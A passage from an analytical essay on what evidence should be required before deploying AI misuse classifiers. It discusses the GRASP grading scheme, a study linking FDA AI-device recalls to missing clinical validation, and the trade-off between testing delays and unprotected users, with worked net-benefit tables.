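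A generous grader could reasonably give the same system a B, because the silent trial measured how often the system would refuse users and how much computation it would need, which is evidence of its likely effect. The final GRASP grade depends on the most advanced stage with good evidence, so a B would hide the lack of labelled external validation. Similarly, the Facebook comment classifier would get an A2 for its natural experiment, whatever share of threats it misses.

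GRASP also has no separate place for adversarial testing, which is often the most important evidence about a misuse classifier. A buyer would learn more from one line for each stage, giving the result, the date, the version tested and who ran the test. The version matters because a C1 for last year's guard model may be weak evidence about this year's. A single letter still lets a buyer see quickly that a product has never gone beyond its developer's own tests.

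### Whether gates prevent failures

The case for gates rests partly on the assumption that products with better evidence fail less often. A study of 950 FDA-authorised AI medical devices, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, offers some support. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

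This is what we would expect if validation caught faults before launch. Many of the recalls were for the kind of error that a test on patients could reveal, and the high number of recalls in the first year suggests that some of the faults were there from the start.

But the comparison can't prove that validation prevented recalls. Nobody assigned devices to validation at random, and makers that pay for it may also write better software. Faults are more likely to be found in devices that more hospitals use. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, which could reflect wider use, pressure to launch early or more diligent reporting. Recalled devices averaged three recalls each, so a few troublesome products can also greatly affect the result.

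Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure. An FDA recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, and a device that nobody checks may never be recalled. The maker of a device with "no reported validation" may have done tests that do not appear in public documents.

AI companies could produce better evidence because they release new versions often. A company could randomly assign half of its minor updates to a two-week silent trial, release the rest after its normal tests, and count how many of each it later had to withdraw. Comparing rare failures would take many updates, but surges in false alarms may be frequent enough to compare.

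### The cost of waiting

The main objection to gates is that they leave people unprotected while a team collects evidence. If classifier B is ready and the example service has no other protection, each week of testing lets through 630 harmful exchanges that B would have caught. Threats also change during testing, so a classifier may be out of date by the time it passes.

Official standards are especially slow to set. Ofcom consulted on its accuracy standards in December 2024 and gave its advice 17 months later, and the government published the standards four months after that. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, quotes Ofcom's explanation that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let companies respond. He thinks a scheme that required dozens of such documents was always likely to take years. A regulator that approved every new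 version of a classifier this way would mostly be approving versions that the developer had already replaced. The regulator would do better to approve the procedure and have an outside assessor check how the company applies it.

How much testing is worth the delay depends on what a flag triggers. Suppose a service has no other protection, and its team believes a new classifier is either as good as B or as bad as A. Launching now is better than waiting if the classifier's expected net benefit is above zero. The team can use the net benefits calculated earlier to work out how confident it needs to be that the classifier is as good as B.

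| Value of p | Net benefit if it is like A | Net benefit if it is like B | Chance of being like B that justifies launching now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +80 | +89 | Any |
| 1% | −11 | +85 | Above 11% |
| 10% | −1,021 | +34 | Above 97% |
| 20% | −2,410 | −35 | None |

(Net benefit per million exchanges, in harmful exchanges caught.)

If flags only go to reviewers and p is 1%, the objection is right, and a team with even modest evidence should switch the classifier on and finish testing it while it runs. If p is 10%, which might suit a more disruptive action, the team should wait unless it is almost certain that the classifier is good. At 20%, neither version should run. If the service already has a classifier, the new one has to beat it, and waiting does less harm.

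Limited release reduces the damage from a wrong guess and quickly shows whether a classifier blocks too much, but it is a poor way to find out how much the classifier misses. If the service turned the classifier on for 5% of exchanges, a version as bad as A would stop about 500 harmless exchanges a day instead of 9,999. The team would see enough harmless traffic in four days to measure a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points. But the classifier would receive only about five harmful exchanges a day, so the team would need 77 days to collect the 384 required to measure sensitivity well. In the meantime, the other 95% of traffic would have no protection from the new classifier.

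A second reply to the objection is provisional approval with an expiry date. The company may use the classifier at once, but permission ends after, say, 60 days unless the missing evidence has arrived. Similarly, a conditional approval for a drug in the European Union lasts one year, and the maker has to keep renewing it while completing its studies. However, a manager can keep extending the classifier's deadline, particularly when it seems to be working. It helps to have someone outside the team approve any extension and to decide beforehand what will replace the classifier if it fails. Without a replacement, the company may have to restrict the feature that the classifier protects.

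The third reply is to ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A company might use a scale like this one.

| What a flag triggers | Evidence before launch | Provisional use |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an exchange to a reviewer | Internal validation and one day of silent running | Yes, for 60 days |
| Blocks a reply | External validation and a one-week silent trial | Yes, for 30 days on part of the traffic |
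| Suspends an account | The same, plus a measured false-positive rate per user | Only if a person confirms each suspension |

The objection about delay is much weaker when a company is relying on a new classifier to make it safe to release a more capable AI model. Nobody can misuse the model until the company releases it, so another month of testing delays the model's benefits without exposing anyone to its risks. If a rival has already released a similar model, waiting prevents less harm, because people can misuse the rival's model instead. Even then, releasing the model early would give those people another source of help while the company relied on a classifier it had not finished testing.
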